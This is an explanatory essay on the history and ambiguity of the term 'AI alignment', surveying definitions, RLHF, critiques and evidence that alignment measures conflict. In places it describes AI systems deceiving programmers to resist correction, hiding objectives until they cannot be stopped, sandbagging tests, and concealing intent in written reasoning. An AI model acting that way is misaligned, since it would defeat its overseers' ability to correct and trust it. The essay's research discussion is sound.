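# Should the term "AI alignment" be replaced? The arguments and the proposed alternatives

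## What is "AI alignment", and where did the phrase come from?

"AI alignment" names both a problem in artificial intelligence and the research field that works on it. Broadly, aligning an AI system means making its aims or behaviour fit a chosen target. People who use the phrase, which dates from about 2014, disagree about the target. Some mean the wishes of the user, some the intentions of the company that built the system, some the values of humanity, and some little more than that the system should not seize control from people.

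In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, David Krueger, an AI researcher and a founding research director of the UK's AI Safety Institute, recalls another researcher telling him, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". Krueger guesses that five years earlier the same person might have said the opposite. His 2021 doctoral thesis noted that "AI alignment" had become more popular than "AI safety" among people working on existential risk, and that it was the more specific term for their work. The researcher he quotes was using "alignment" to keep a distance from people who worried about extinction, although the word had once been associated with them. One remark is thin evidence of a trend.

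An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent loss. AI safety is work to prevent harm from AI systems, though some people use the term only for preventing catastrophes. AI ethics is the research tradition that studies bias, accountability, power and social harm in AI systems.

### Before "alignment"

People worried about this problem before it had a name. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that before we give a purpose to a machine we cannot effectively interfere with, we had better be quite sure it is the purpose we really desire. In the 2000s Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, called the goal "friendly AI". The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, wrote instead of "the control problem", the problem of how people could control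 what a machine much cleverer than themselves would do. He treated it as a version of the problem employers have with employees whose interests differ from the firm's, with the AI as the employee.

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which MIRI released in October 2014, gives a short version of the reasoning. It examines how to build a system that lets its makers correct it. Suppose an agent maximises a utility function *U*, a rule that scores outcomes, but its programmers meant to give it a different function, *U\**. The agent may well find this out. But it still judges every option by *U*, and a future in which it pursues *U\** instead scores badly. So it has a reason to stop the programmers from correcting the mistake, if necessary by deceiving them.

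Soares and colleagues use the word "aligned" when they reject an obvious fix, which is to add a penalty for deception. An agent under such a penalty still gains by changing what its programmers believe, so it has a reason to look for a way of doing so that the penalty doesn't cover. They argue that having any reason to look implies that its interests "aren't aligned with the programmers'", even if the search turns up nothing. They wanted a machine in which the incentive never arises, not one that "wants to resist its creators but cannot", so "aligned" in this early use is close to the opposite of "restrained".

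But the term was not yet the name of a field. MIRI's 2014 announcement, *New paper: “Corrigibility”*, presented corrigibility as a new problem area in "Friendly AI research".

### Three months in 2014

The next piece of the phrase came from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook. In *Of myths and moonshine*, an essay published on Edge.org on 14 November, Russell (2014) worried about machines' competence rather than the possibility that they might become conscious and turn on us. A capable machine chooses actions that score well on the function its designer specified, but that function may not match "the values of the human race", which are also hard to pin down.

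Russell explained mathematically why a small mismatch matters, in a passage that FHI, Bostrom's institute at Oxford, later reproduced. Suppose a system controls *n* variables, but its objective depends on only *k* of them, with *k* smaller than *n*. The system will often push the other variables to extreme values if doing so improves the objective even slightly. If a driverless car's objective is to reach the airport as fast as possible, with no term for the passenger's comfort, nothing in that objective favors slowing down for the bends. When people care about one of the neglected variables, the "optimal" solution can be dreadful.

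He concluded that the field should change its goal from pure intelligence to intelligence "provably aligned with human values". He also used the phrase "the value alignment problem", and said that researchers would have to solve it "even for relatively unintelligent AI systems" that operate around people. The first prominent use of the term therefore covered household robots as well as superintelligence. The idea spread quickly. By April 2015, the interviewer in Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015) was asking Russell to explain what "provably aligned" meant.

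On 23 December 2014, MIRI published a research agenda that formally defined the term, as its *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) records. The agenda, Soares and Fallenstein's *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (2014), calls a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals". (The surviving early text cites work from 2015, so it may differ in places from what MIRI released that December.) The agenda divides the task into three parts: building a machine that sticks to whatever goals its designers set, specifying good goals with mathematical precision, and making sure that the machine helps its programmers fix the mistakes that the first version is bound to contain.

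This definition is narrower than Russell's because it applies only to machines smarter than people, but wider because it requires both reliability and good goals, so a superintelligence faithfully serving a tyrant would not count as aligned. When Soares and Fallenstein revised the agenda under the title *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, they widened the definition again in a footnote. They suggested that "aligned with the interests of sentient beings" might be a more careful wording, since they did not want to benefit humans at the expense of animals or sentient machines.

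### Who coined it?

Accounts of where the phrase came from conflict, and nobody has settled the question. Yudkowsky and Soares, in online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, credit the *Corrigibility* paper with introducing the term "AI alignment problem". The paper's opening sections give that claim modest support. They use "aligned" twice, as an ordinary adjective, and MIRI's announcement of the paper still used the old name.

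In *When was the term AI alignment coined*, a discussion on the LessWrong forum, one contributor points instead to the December agenda as the first MIRI paper to use the term. Another, writing as a member of MIRI, remembers Russell suggesting the word to the institute in 2014, before anyone used it in public. In a follow-up note, MIRI's Rob Bensinger writes that drafts of the agenda still said "Friendly AI" on 23 October and had switched to "aligned AI" by 20 November. Russell's essay appeared between those dates, on 14 November, which fits the recollection. But a later commenter reports asking Russell about this at an event and says he denied coining the name.

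A LessWrong answer under the heading *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety* identified a possible earlier source, a 2002 conference paper by Shapiro and Shachter on "value alignment". The paper had been cited 18 times in nearly two decades, and it is unclear whether Russell knew of it.

Some of the conflict arises because these people are talking about different phrases. Russell used "the value alignment problem" in print in November 2014. Soares and Fallenstein defined "aligned" as a technical term a month later. Yudkowsky was using "AI alignment" as the name of a whole field certainly by 2016 and perhaps by 2015. People's memories differ on who first used any of these terms in speech.

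The MIRI contributor in *When was the term AI alignment coined* gives two reasons why MIRI dropped the word "value". The institute did not want readers to mistake one part of the problem, getting a machine to learn what people value, for the whole. "Value alignment" could also suggest that humans and machines each have values of their own that somebody has to reconcile.

Yudkowsky also had reasons for preferring the new phrase to the older alternatives. He gave them on Arbital, a reference site he helped start, in a passage that commenters on *A note on terminology* quote at length. "Control problem" sounded adversarial to him, as though the rocket were already pointing the wrong way and somebody had to wrestle with it. "AI safety" made the work sound like an extra. Engineers have no separate theory of "bridge safety", because making a bridge stay up is part of building it. He thought that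 pointing an AI in the right direction should likewise be part of building it.

### Trying to help and actually helping

In 2018 Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, proposed the definition that many researchers now start from. His post "Clarifying 'AI alignment'" defines an AI as aligned with its operator when it is *trying* to do what the operator wants it to do. Christiano had previously written about "AI control", but he switched to "alignment" around 2017 and renamed his blog to match.

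The key word in that sentence is "trying". In Christiano's own example, an assistant buys you apples because it believes you like them, when in fact you prefer oranges. Christiano would still call the assistant aligned, because it was trying to get you what you wanted. The same applies when the stakes are higher. If a company asks an AI system to free some disk space, and the system deletes the only copy of the payroll records because it mistakenly believes there is a backup, it is aligned even though it has caused a disaster. But a system that carries out every request perfectly for a year is misaligned if it does so because it has worked out that good behaviour will get it access to the company's bank accounts, which it wants for its own purposes.

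So the definition concerns motive, not knowledge or skill. This appeals to anyone trying to define a distinct research problem. *A note on terminology* points out that if "alignment" meant getting AI systems to *do* what we want, the natural reply would be that most AI research is about that. The definition does not settle whose wishes count when the user and the developer want different things. It also does not require those wishes to be good, so a system that tries its best to help a fraudster is aligned with the fraudster.

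Christiano's idea and Russell's differ on that last case. Value alignment requires a system to act in accordance with human values, however people choose those values, so a system that helped with fraud would presumably not be value-aligned. Christiano later called his version "intent alignment" to distinguish the two.

He made that change after a long argument about history. Yudkowsky's Arbital page had defined "AI alignment" as the overarching research topic of how to develop advanced machine intelligence "such that running them produces good outcomes in the real world". Under this definition, alignment covers anything the good outcome depends on. The page explicitly included estimating how fast an AI might gain capability, which is unrelated to any machine's motives.

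In comments quoted in *A note on terminology*, Christiano says he thinks this is a very bad definition. Most people in AI believe their work helps AI turn out well, so they could all claim to be doing alignment. AI ethics research would qualify if it improves the outcome, and so would capability research if more capable systems produce better results. One of his examples is making an AI better at politics so that it doesn't accidentally start a war. This fits the broad definition, but he doubts that many people at the time would have called it value alignment.

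He has pointed out that nobody could apply the broad definition without first settling a dispute about the world. Two researchers who disagree about whether a project will make the future go better would also have to disagree about whether it counts as alignment research, so an argument over evidence becomes an argument over what the term means. He adds that people who define the term so widely can't reasonably complain when others use it for whatever they like.

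Those who favor the broad sense argue mostly from history. A commenter debating Christiano cited several early texts, including the Arbital page, to show that the broad sense came first. Christiano at first replied that the page was later than his own usage, then checked and conceded that it was older. He still granted only that some people used the phrase broadly, or so vaguely that it had no agreed meaning. One of the cited texts, a 2017 post by Vladimir Slepnev, supports his point about vagueness fairly well. It describes alignment as ensuring that future machines have "goals aligned with the goals of humanity" and then invites research on related social, economic and political issues. The commenter cited it as an example of the broad meaning, but Christiano thought it used the narrow one.

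The 2014 documents do not settle the dispute, because both meanings appear in them. According to Bensinger's note, before MIRI's drafts used the phrase "aligned AI", they described a system "reliably aligned with the intentions of its programmers", which is nearly the definition Christiano gave four years later. That same autumn, Russell was writing about the values of the human race. None of these early definitions limits alignment to preventing extinction, even though many of the people using the word were thinking about extinction.

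In practice the narrow sense has gained ground. One defender of the broad definition, commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum post *AI alignment shouldn't be conflated with AI moral achievement*, says he had wanted to keep that definition partly to remind AI companies that their obligations go beyond making AI do what people want. He admits that he seems to have lost the argument.

### From the forums to the product

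Only a small group used the phrase in its first few years. *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety* traces how its use spread. Rohin Shah put it in the title of a newsletter in April 2018, and a dedicated research site, the Alignment Forum, opened that July. Wikipedia's editors adopted it in April 2020, and Brian Christian's popular book *The Alignment Problem* followed in October. By then both OpenAI and DeepMind were using the word for their own research. Russell, however, had moved away from the phrase. He tried "robustly beneficial AI" and "provably beneficial AI", and by 2019 had returned to "the problem of control".

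Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method, brought the word "alignment" into everyday product work. In RLHF, a language model produces several answers to the same request, and people rank them. Developers use the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how highly a person would rate an answer. They then adjust the first model over many rounds so that its answers score better with the second. Christiano was the lead author of an influential 2017 paper on the method, when the test cases were simulated robots and Atari games.

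In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, including Christiano, used human feedback to train GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. GPT-3 had learned to continue text, not to answer requests. When OpenAI's staff asked it to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced more requests of the same kind. Ouyang and colleagues described such models as "not aligned with their users". They hired about 40 contractors to write model answers and rank outputs, and trained GPT-3 on the results. The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

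Ouyang and colleagues made clear that they had fitted the model to the stated preferences of a particular group of people, mostly their contractors and themselves, and not to "human values" in some larger sense. They presented the work as one step in a longer programme aimed at much more capable systems. The work was also an immediate commercial success. OpenAI had already made the InstructGPT models the default for its paying developers in January 2022, and in November it released ChatGPT, which it trained in much the same way.

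Christiano's definition made this use of the word possible, or at least respectable. If alignment means trying to do what the operator wants, then training a chatbot to follow instructions plausibly counts, even without a superintelligence. But only getting a model to follow instructions it already understands bears on what it is trying to do, while teaching it to understand them improves its ability. RLHF mixes the two, and a product team has little reason to separate them. One commenter on *A note on terminology* complains that researchers in industry now say "alignment" when they mean fine-tuning a model to know more, or to satisfy customers better. Someone with that job can truthfully say they work on alignment without having any view about human extinction.

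## Does the phrase mean too many different things?

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) observe that people in AI safety often use "the alignment problem" to describe failures as varied as a chatbot insulting people, a chatbot inventing a court case and an AI agent moving money without permission.

Critics of the term "alignment" object that people use it with different meanings in the same papers and meetings, and that work which counts as progress under one meaning may count as a setback under another. Many other words with several meanings, such as "bank", do no harm because the context shows which meaning is intended.

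### Aligned with what?

*Position* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026), a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences, makes this complaint at length. It begins with the grammar of the word, which describes a relation between two things. If a builder says that a shelf is aligned, the customer still has to ask whether he means with the floor, the window or the other shelves. So anyone who talks about AI alignment needs to say what they are trying to align and with what.

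Arguments about alignment tend to be about the second answer, for example whether the target should be the user's wishes or humanity's values. Jha and colleagues think people often disagree about the first answer too. They find three main pairs of answers in the research literature. The examples of failure here are only illustrations.

| Sense | The thing to align | The target | A failure |
|---|---|---|---|
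| Task reliability | A system's behaviour on tasks that people can measure | What its developers intend | A coding assistant writes a program that crashes |
| Social judiciousness | A system in use, together with its setting | Some outside standard of what is good for society | A news feed wins more clicks and makes its readers hate each other |
| Takeover avoidance | The goals of future, very capable AI | Any goals that don't lead it to seize control | A system hides its real objective until nobody can stop it |

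Under the definition of task reliability, a system is misaligned to the extent that its outputs fall short of the most competent possible outputs in any respect. Taken literally, this means that a chess program that plays the second-best move is slightly misaligned. Alignment in this sense is almost the same as ability. Jha and colleagues place InstructGPT in this category, along with most work on fine-tuning chatbots.

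Social judiciousness concerns the effects of a system in use, so it can't be judged from the model alone. A feed that maximises clicks may be socially injudicious even if it does exactly what its designers asked and nobody made a technical mistake. Jha and colleagues distinguish problems caused by biased, unrepresentative or unreliable training data from those caused by powerful or malicious people using a system for their own ends. The remedies differ, and can even conflict. More varied training photographs might fix a face-recognition program's errors on darker-skinned people, but a critic who objects to the police having such a program at all may think the more accurate version is worse.

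Takeover avoidance rests on the argument in *Corrigibility* that a capable system with the wrong objective has a reason to conceal it from anyone who might interfere. According to Jha and colleagues, researchers first used the exact phrase "AI alignment" in this sense, around 2016, and the other uses followed as academics and companies picked it up. This account may be right about the phrase, but it is less true of the idea, since Russell was already worrying about household robots in 2014.

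The table has no separate row for Christiano's intent alignment. His well-meaning assistant that buys the wrong fruit is aligned by his definition but misaligned in the first sense, because it fails at the task. It doesn't harm society or plot anything. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that their list is incomplete, but this is a serious omission because intent is the part of the subject that is easiest to separate from ability, and their argument about conflict depends heavily on ability.

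### Why the three aims might compete

Jha and colleagues argue in two steps that work on AI alignment in one of its three senses can hurt alignment in another. If it couldn't, having three meanings would be a nuisance at most.

They first divide harms by their cause. Some AI systems do damage because they aren't good enough. Software that predicts crime, for example, may learn shallow or biased associations from its training data and send police to the wrong streets. Other systems would do damage because they are very good at something and someone or something has directed that skill at the wrong goal. Fear of takeover concerns only this second kind, since an incompetent machine couldn't seize control. Social harm can be of either kind. The faulty crime software is an example of the first, and a highly persuasive chatbot used by a propagandist is an example of the second.

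A researcher who worries about faulty systems wants better ones, but one who worries about takeover may see the improvement itself as the danger, at least without new safeguards. Someone who cares only about task reliability has no particular disaster in mind.

The second step distinguishes checking that a system does what people want from checking that it avoids what they don't want. Jha and colleagues concede that the two tests can be the same in formal logic, but say that they differ in practice. A developer can set a model a thousand mathematics problems and count the right answers, but nobody can write down every way in which it might misbehave. The formal equivalence is simple to show. If *Da* means "the system does *a*" and *Wa* means "we want it to do *a*", then "we want everything it does" is ∀*a* (*Da* → *Wa*), and "it does nothing that we don't want" is ∀*a* (¬*Wa* → ¬*Da*). Each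 follows from the other.

They concede more than they need to. "It does what we want" would more naturally mean that the system performs every act we want from it, ∀*a* (*Wa* → *Da*), which is not equivalent to either of their formulas. An unplugged computer does nothing we don't want, but it also does nothing useful, so the two checks differ in logic as well as in practice.

One of their examples is that o3 and o4-mini, two models OpenAI released in 2025, made false statements about people more often than the company's earlier GPT-4.5 did. This shows that a newer model can get worse at something while its makers are improving it at mathematics. But a false statement is also a failure at the task, so the conflict is within task reliability. The click-maximising feed is a better example, because it passes every check on clicks and nobody has included addiction among the things to check.

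The best example may come from a 2025 OpenAI report by Baker and colleagues. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and a developer can train a model until nothing in that reasoning looks objectionable. This training may leave the bad behaviour in place and teach the model to hide its intent. Task reliability then appears to improve because the outputs look better, but anyone watching for deception has lost a source of warning.

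### One change to a model, three verdicts

Suppose a company wants its assistant to make fewer false statements. It collects thousands of factual questions, rewards the assistant for correct answers and for admitting ignorance, and penalises it for confidently making up answers.

For task reliability this is plainly a gain. A pharmacist who asks about a dose is more likely to get the right one.

Correcting users more often is mostly a gain for social judiciousness too, because less misinformation spreads. A few people would hesitate, because it also gives the model's developer more influence over what users believe. Jha and colleagues mention that some researchers already worry about this kind of concentration of power.

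For takeover avoidance, the verdict depends on what else the model has learned to get right. This may include facts about itself, such as that it is an AI system, which company built it, how companies test their systems and what they do with the ones that fail. Researchers call this knowledge situational awareness. A model with bad aims could use it to behave well in tests and badly elsewhere, or to "sandbag", which means deliberately underperforming on a test so that its makers underestimate it. A researcher who cares most about takeover might therefore oppose the training unless it came with specific countermeasures.

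*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, uses "evaluation awareness" to mean that a model recognises it is in a test and acts on that. The paper warns that this could break the link between a model's behaviour in tests and in real use. Even someone who thinks takeover is a fantasy has a reason to care about this, because it affects whether tests are useful.

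The first part is routine to measure, because developers can count false statements. Jha and colleagues argue that training against false statements also increases a model's situational awareness, but they offer no measurements of this. They leave it as a question for future experiments, along with whether more situational awareness goes with more sandbagging on safety tests.

The nearest evidence is about other kinds of training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews work on how often models write that they seem to be in a test. In OLMo-3, an open model, such remarks were almost absent after the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They became much more common with training on example answers, less common with training on preferences between answers, and more common again with training that rewarded the model for solving problems with checkable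 solutions. So ordinary training can change this awareness a good deal, in either direction. None of these stages isolates the effect of making a model more truthful.

It is also unclear how much this awareness matters. The review cites Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, who found that such remarks had little causal effect on open models' benchmark performance, but it also cites Aranguri and Bloom, who found that the remarks made one model refuse dangerous requests more often. Remarks are a poor measure of what a model knows, too. In another experiment the review describes, models trained on made-up documents about the design of safety tests then scored as safer on such tests, without ever mentioning that they might be in one. This result is close to the worry, because a tester could not have learned from the models' writing why their scores improved.

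The example also works only if the model has bad aims. If the assistant is trying to help, knowing more about its own situation is harmless and possibly useful. Someone who uses Christiano's definition would say that the training doesn't change how aligned the model is, but makes any existing misalignment more dangerous. They might still oppose the training, but they would be disagreeing with the company about a risk, not about the meaning of "alignment".

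### Six problems with one name

Jha had been working on this complaint for some time. Grietzer (2024), in *The Problem With the Word ‘Alignment’*, drew on Jha's internal writings at the AI Objectives Institute, an organisation that studies how AI and human institutions shape each other. The essay lists six problems, and Grietzer claims that at least some people in the field know each one as "the alignment problem":

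1. stopping AI agents from developing aims that lead them to take over;
2. making an AI system's reasoning intelligible to people;
3. getting AI to solve problems the way a user or designer specifies them;
4. making sure that AI strengthens people's ability to run their own lives and doesn't wear it away;
5. getting advanced agents to learn a human utility function, that is, a rule that scores outcomes as people would;
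6. making sure that AI leads to good results for society in the long run.

The first, third and sixth are close to the three senses in the later ICML paper. The others make the list messier. One commenter on the essay pointed out that intelligible reasoning is mostly a means of achieving something else. Another reader asked how the first problem differs from the fourth. One of the essay's writers answered that an AI could solve the first but completely fail the fourth by leaving humanity alive and happy while making every decision on its behalf.

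The essay contains no count of who uses the word for what, and one commenter disputes parts of the list. In his experience people usually call the first "the control problem" and the second "interpretability". But the argument doesn't really need all six. Grietzer's main concern is that anyone who calls one of them *the* alignment problem has quietly adopted a theory about the rest. A researcher who publishes a better way of following instructions as "alignment work" may believe that progress there will carry over to the larger dangers. A colleague who thinks about extinction calls the same work ordinary product development with a safety label on it. They could argue about whether following instructions today tells anyone much about takeover later, and they argue about who is entitled to the word instead. (Grietzer also thinks that "alignment" smuggles in assumptions about what a solution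 would look like, which is a different objection.)

One commenter compared "alignment" to "ethics". Someone who studies ethics might be writing rules for allocating donated organs or asking whether moral claims can be true, but the label still narrows down the subject, and nobody proposes to abolish it. The essay's co-author replied that a name for the whole family of problems would be fine, and that the trouble starts when people talk past each other. The co-author gave the example of an ICML workshop where "alignment" mostly meant task reliability.

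I think most readers would say that both are right, but about different sentences. "She works on ethics" is useful to know about someone, while "this product is ethical" is nearly useless until somebody says by what standard, and the same is true of "this model is aligned."

### The empty signifier

In *The Empty Signifier Problem*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) borrow a harsher criticism from political theory. The theorist Ernesto Laclau used "empty signifier" for a word with no fixed content that many groups can rally behind. For example, every voter can support "change" on a campaign poster because each gives it their own meaning. Laclau thought this emptiness serves power, because people unite behind the word and whoever is dominant decides what it means in practice.

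Kirk and colleagues think that "alignment" works in much the same way. Hardly anyone objects to AI that is aligned with human values, but a developer can't train a model on that phrase alone. Somebody has to show answers to particular people and ask them a particular question, so the developer must decide what to ask about and whose opinion counts.

They sort these decisions with two distinctions. The question can be *broad*, about quality in general, or *specific*, about a trait such as honesty or harmlessness. The instructions can be *prescriptive*, where the developer defines the terms in detail, or *descriptive*, where each rater decides what the terms mean. For example, a rater might compare two answers to a tenant who has asked a chatbot how to get a deposit back from a landlord.

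| | Broad | Specific |
|---|---|---|
| **Descriptive** | "Which answer is better?" | "Which answer is less harmful? Use your own idea of harm." |
| **Prescriptive** | "Which answer is better? A better answer gets the law right, says what to do next and stays short. Getting the law right matters most." | "Which answer is less harmful? Count an answer as harmful only if it tells the tenant to break the law or the lease. Ignore rudeness." |

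If one of the two answers advises the tenant to skip the last month's rent, which the lease forbids, a rater who has lost a deposit to a bad landlord might well choose that answer under either descriptive instruction. The same rater would have to mark it as harmful under the specific and prescriptive instruction. A company could train a model on either set of ratings and call the result aligned.

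Real datasets fall into all four boxes. Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous models, asks which answer is better. Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI asked raters which summary was best and explained at length what makes a summary good. At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues chose helpfulness and harmlessness as the traits to judge but mostly let the raters interpret them. For OpenAI's WebGPT, a model that answers questions by searching the web, Nakano and colleagues gave contractors a video and detailed instructions. Perhaps the purest case in the collection is by Liu and colleagues, who asked raters how much an edit had improved a response's "alignment with human values" without defining the phrase.

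How to interpret disagreement between raters also depends on whether the instructions define harm. If they do, at least one of two raters who disagree has made a mistake, and averaging their answers is reasonable. When raters rely on their own ideas of harm instead, the disagreement is itself a finding, and the average may not match anyone's view. Kirk and colleagues identify one paper that treats disagreement both ways on a single page.

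They are also suspicious of the descriptive approach when it seems open to everyone. A company that lets people answer "which is better?" freely may have asked only a few dozen contractors in the United States, whose answers are then taken to show what humans in general want.

This argument is persuasive about datasets but less so about power, because showing that a word is vague doesn't show that anyone benefits from keeping it vague. One of their own examples is evidence against the claim about power. They praise Ouyang and colleagues for being open about whose preferences had shaped InstructGPT, and Ouyang and colleagues managed to be precise about this while using the word "alignment" throughout their paper.

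Another limit of the scheme is that all four boxes concern answers that a rater can read. None covers what the model was trying to do, or what happens to society when millions of people use it. A developer could fill in every detail that Kirk and colleagues ask for without addressing takeover avoidance. Kirk and colleagues make the modest request that researchers report which box they are in. They don't favour any one box, and they don't want researchers to drop the word "alignment".

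### Could the aims still fit together?

One defense of the phrase is that it names a single large aim, AI that turns out well, which includes reliability, social effects and human control. Jha and colleagues call this implausible. They argue that no single aim can unite two others if some change to a model helps one and hurts the other, and they compare the aims to "red all over" and "green all over".

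That goes too far, because a system could be reliable, do society no damage and have no goal of seizing power, all at once. Steps toward one of these aims can conflict with steps toward another even if all of them belong to one larger aim. A drug that lowers blood pressure may strain the kidneys, for example, but doctors still talk about "health" as one aim that includes both.

The single large aim has a different weakness, which Christiano found in Yudkowsky's broad definition. It turns disputes about the future into disputes about what counts as alignment. Jha and colleagues observe that hardly anybody wants an AI takeover, so researchers who put other aims first presumably think that a takeover is unlikely. That is a disagreement about facts, but an umbrella word makes it easy to mistake for a disagreement about values.

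A more moderate defence is that the aims differ in principle but rarely conflict in practice. Jha and colleagues take this one more seriously. They agree that filtering training data could help prevent both takeover and social harm without making models much worse at their tasks, and that independent testing of models could be useful from several points of view. But they worry that a regulator who wants to know about racial bias could end up with an audit of whether the model can copy itself to other computers, or the reverse. They also say they have found no positive argument in the literature that the aims broadly agree.

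Two papers offer some evidence that the behaviours grouped under "alignment" are related. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tests 37 of them, including honesty and resistance to manipulation, and finds that models which do well on some tend to do well on the others. The pattern is strong enough to produce a single "general factor", like the one found in research on human intelligence. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) compares several models on a varied set of alignment tests and finds that a few underlying factors account for much of the variation in scores. Because they had so few models, the researchers also shuffled the scores 10,000 times to see how much structure chance alone would produce.

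These results are evidence against the aims being unrelated, but much weaker evidence about whether they compete. Rich households tend to own both bigger houses and bigger cars, even though money spent on the house can't be spent on the car. Similarly, a company that puts a lot of effort into training may produce a model that scores well on everything, even if each change to that model makes it worse at something. If models behave better when they recognise a test, the scores could also be correlated partly because some models are better at recognising tests.

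Two studies found that improving a small model on one aim of alignment can make it worse on another. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, trained four models, the largest of about 7 billion parameters, with human feedback from a public dataset of general preferences. On average the models became 31% better at recognising immoral acts, but they also became 25% less truthful, leaked 12% more private information and agreed with stereotypes about social groups 150% more often. Li and colleagues suspect that the training taught the models to agree with whatever the user said, including stereotypes. Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, found that pushing a model towards truthful answers weakened its refusals of harmful requests, slightly at mild settings and badly at strong ones.

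Comparisons across models can also show that measures of alignment diverge. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) scored dozens of language models on general ability and checked how closely various safety tests tracked those scores. A correlation of 100% means that a test ranks the models in exactly the order of their ability, and a negative one means that abler models tend to do worse. The correlation was 79% for a test of how much people prefer a model's answers and 81% for TruthfulQA, which checks for common misconceptions. It was −67% for resistance to sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Three tests of social bias correlated only weakly with ability, whether positively or negatively. So a developer who made a bigger model in 2024 could expect it to look more aligned on the first two measures and less aligned on sycophancy.

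These models are old, most are small by current standards, and developers who know about a side effect can train against it, so the conflicts may not be permanent. Still, the results make it hard to assume that improving one thing called alignment improves the rest. None of them measures the conflict that Jha and colleagues care about most, between making present systems more competent and keeping future ones from taking over.

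The remaining complaint is that Jha and colleagues have no data behind their argument. They answer that researchers have to sort out the concepts before they can count anything. Citation studies, for instance, can show that two communities ignore each other, but not that their aims conflict. This is a good answer to anyone who wanted a survey of definitions, and nobody could design an experiment on truthfulness and scheming while using one word for both outcomes. But researchers still need data to establish whether the aims compete in practice, and how often. The evidence so far suggests that some of them sometimes do, though the most alarming case is still a hypothesis.

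### Is ambiguity a reason to drop the word?

Jha and colleagues end with five recommendations, and dropping the word isn't one of them.

The first is to separate the future a researcher wants for society from the property of a model that the researcher is studying. People who share a fear about the future can still disagree about what to build. Their example is "gradual disempowerment", a slow loss of human influence to AI. Someone who fears it might try to make chatbots less sycophantic, so that people don't sink into private delusions. Someone else with the same fear might object, because a chatbot that overrules its users gives power to the company that runs it.

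Next they want people to be frank about differences of method, especially how much speculation each side will tolerate. Researchers who study social harm often call AI takeover speculative. Jha and colleagues reply that predicting how a product will change society also takes speculation, and that the two differ in degree.

The third recommendation is that authors name what they are aligning and what they are aligning it with, and that conferences divide alignment submissions by subfield, each with suitable reviewers. Naming both takes one sentence. Separate reviewers are riskier because, although they might judge papers more competently, they might also make it easier for the groups never to read each other's work. Jha and colleagues themselves warn against treating their three categories as fixed.

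The fourth is to use qualified terms. Researchers who worry about AI takeover can't experiment on a superintelligence because none exists, so they study proxy questions, such as whether a current model behaves as though it had stable preferences. Calling this work "preference alignment" would let sceptics question whether models have preferences without rejecting the larger concern, and let sympathisers ask what the results imply for more powerful systems.

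Finally, they want researchers to explain the differences to policymakers, who now write the word into law. The EU's AI Act, for example, mentions alignment with human intent.

All of this is compatible with keeping the phrase, since speakers can resolve the ambiguity by saying which sense they mean. A replacement wouldn't remove the need to do so. Yudkowsky preferred "alignment" partly because "control" and "safety" gave people the wrong idea, but within a decade people were also using the word for making chatbots write better summaries. Any successor that became popular and that companies found flattering would probably broaden in meaning the same way.

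The ambiguity justifies a stricter rule than asking writers to be clear. Readers can tolerate a loose meaning when "aligned" describes a whole field. But when a company uses the word to report a result, or a regulator uses it to set a requirement, the sentence should still hold if the word is replaced with its definition. "Our new model is better aligned" might become "our contractors preferred its answers", which is a respectable finding but a much weaker claim than many readers would have understood from the original. To justify abandoning the word altogether, critics would have to show that it keeps misleading people even after it has been defined.

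## Does calling a system "aligned" make it sound safer than it is?

In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* (2026), Krueger describes five confusions in how people use the word "alignment" and argues that all of them make the situation seem better than it is. If people were merely using the word loosely, the resulting mistakes should leave some listeners too worried and others not worried enough.

### Krueger's five confusions

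Krueger distinguishes aligning an AI system from finding out whether it is aligned, which he calls the assurance problem. He suspects that assurance may be much harder, because developers don't write a model's goals into it. They reward some behaviour and discourage the rest, and a model trained this way may have learned to behave well only when observed, like a dog that has learned not to steal food while someone is in the kitchen. So when a company announces that its model is aligned, Krueger takes this to mean that the model seems aligned to its developers.

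The companies do have better evidence of alignment than an impression. Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, describes how they test for it in *Alignment is not solved*, a post from January 2026. One AI model, the auditor, is given a scenario, such as a shopping assistant on an illegal market or a system that faces shutdown unless it harms someone. The auditor tries to get the model being tested to misbehave, and another model judges the transcript. Leike calls this method very imperfect but the best measure of alignment available.

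An audit like this can show that a model misbehaves. If it finds nothing, the model may be well behaved, the auditor may have tried the wrong scenarios, or the model may have recognised the test. Leike's team investigated the last possibility by removing some training data that had made one model, Claude Opus 4.5, unusually alert to tests. The finished model was both less alert and less misaligned. Leike concludes that test awareness explains little of Anthropic's recent progress. This is the right kind of evidence, but the conclusion is still a company's best guess about its own product.

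Krueger also objects that people talk about alignment as something a system either has or lacks. Every existing model misbehaves sometimes, so the useful question is how much alignment is enough, and he says nobody knows. Russell has suggested nuclear reactors as a benchmark. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026) reports that he said in December 2025 that companies would have to make their systems "millions of times safer" to match the risks people accept from reactors.

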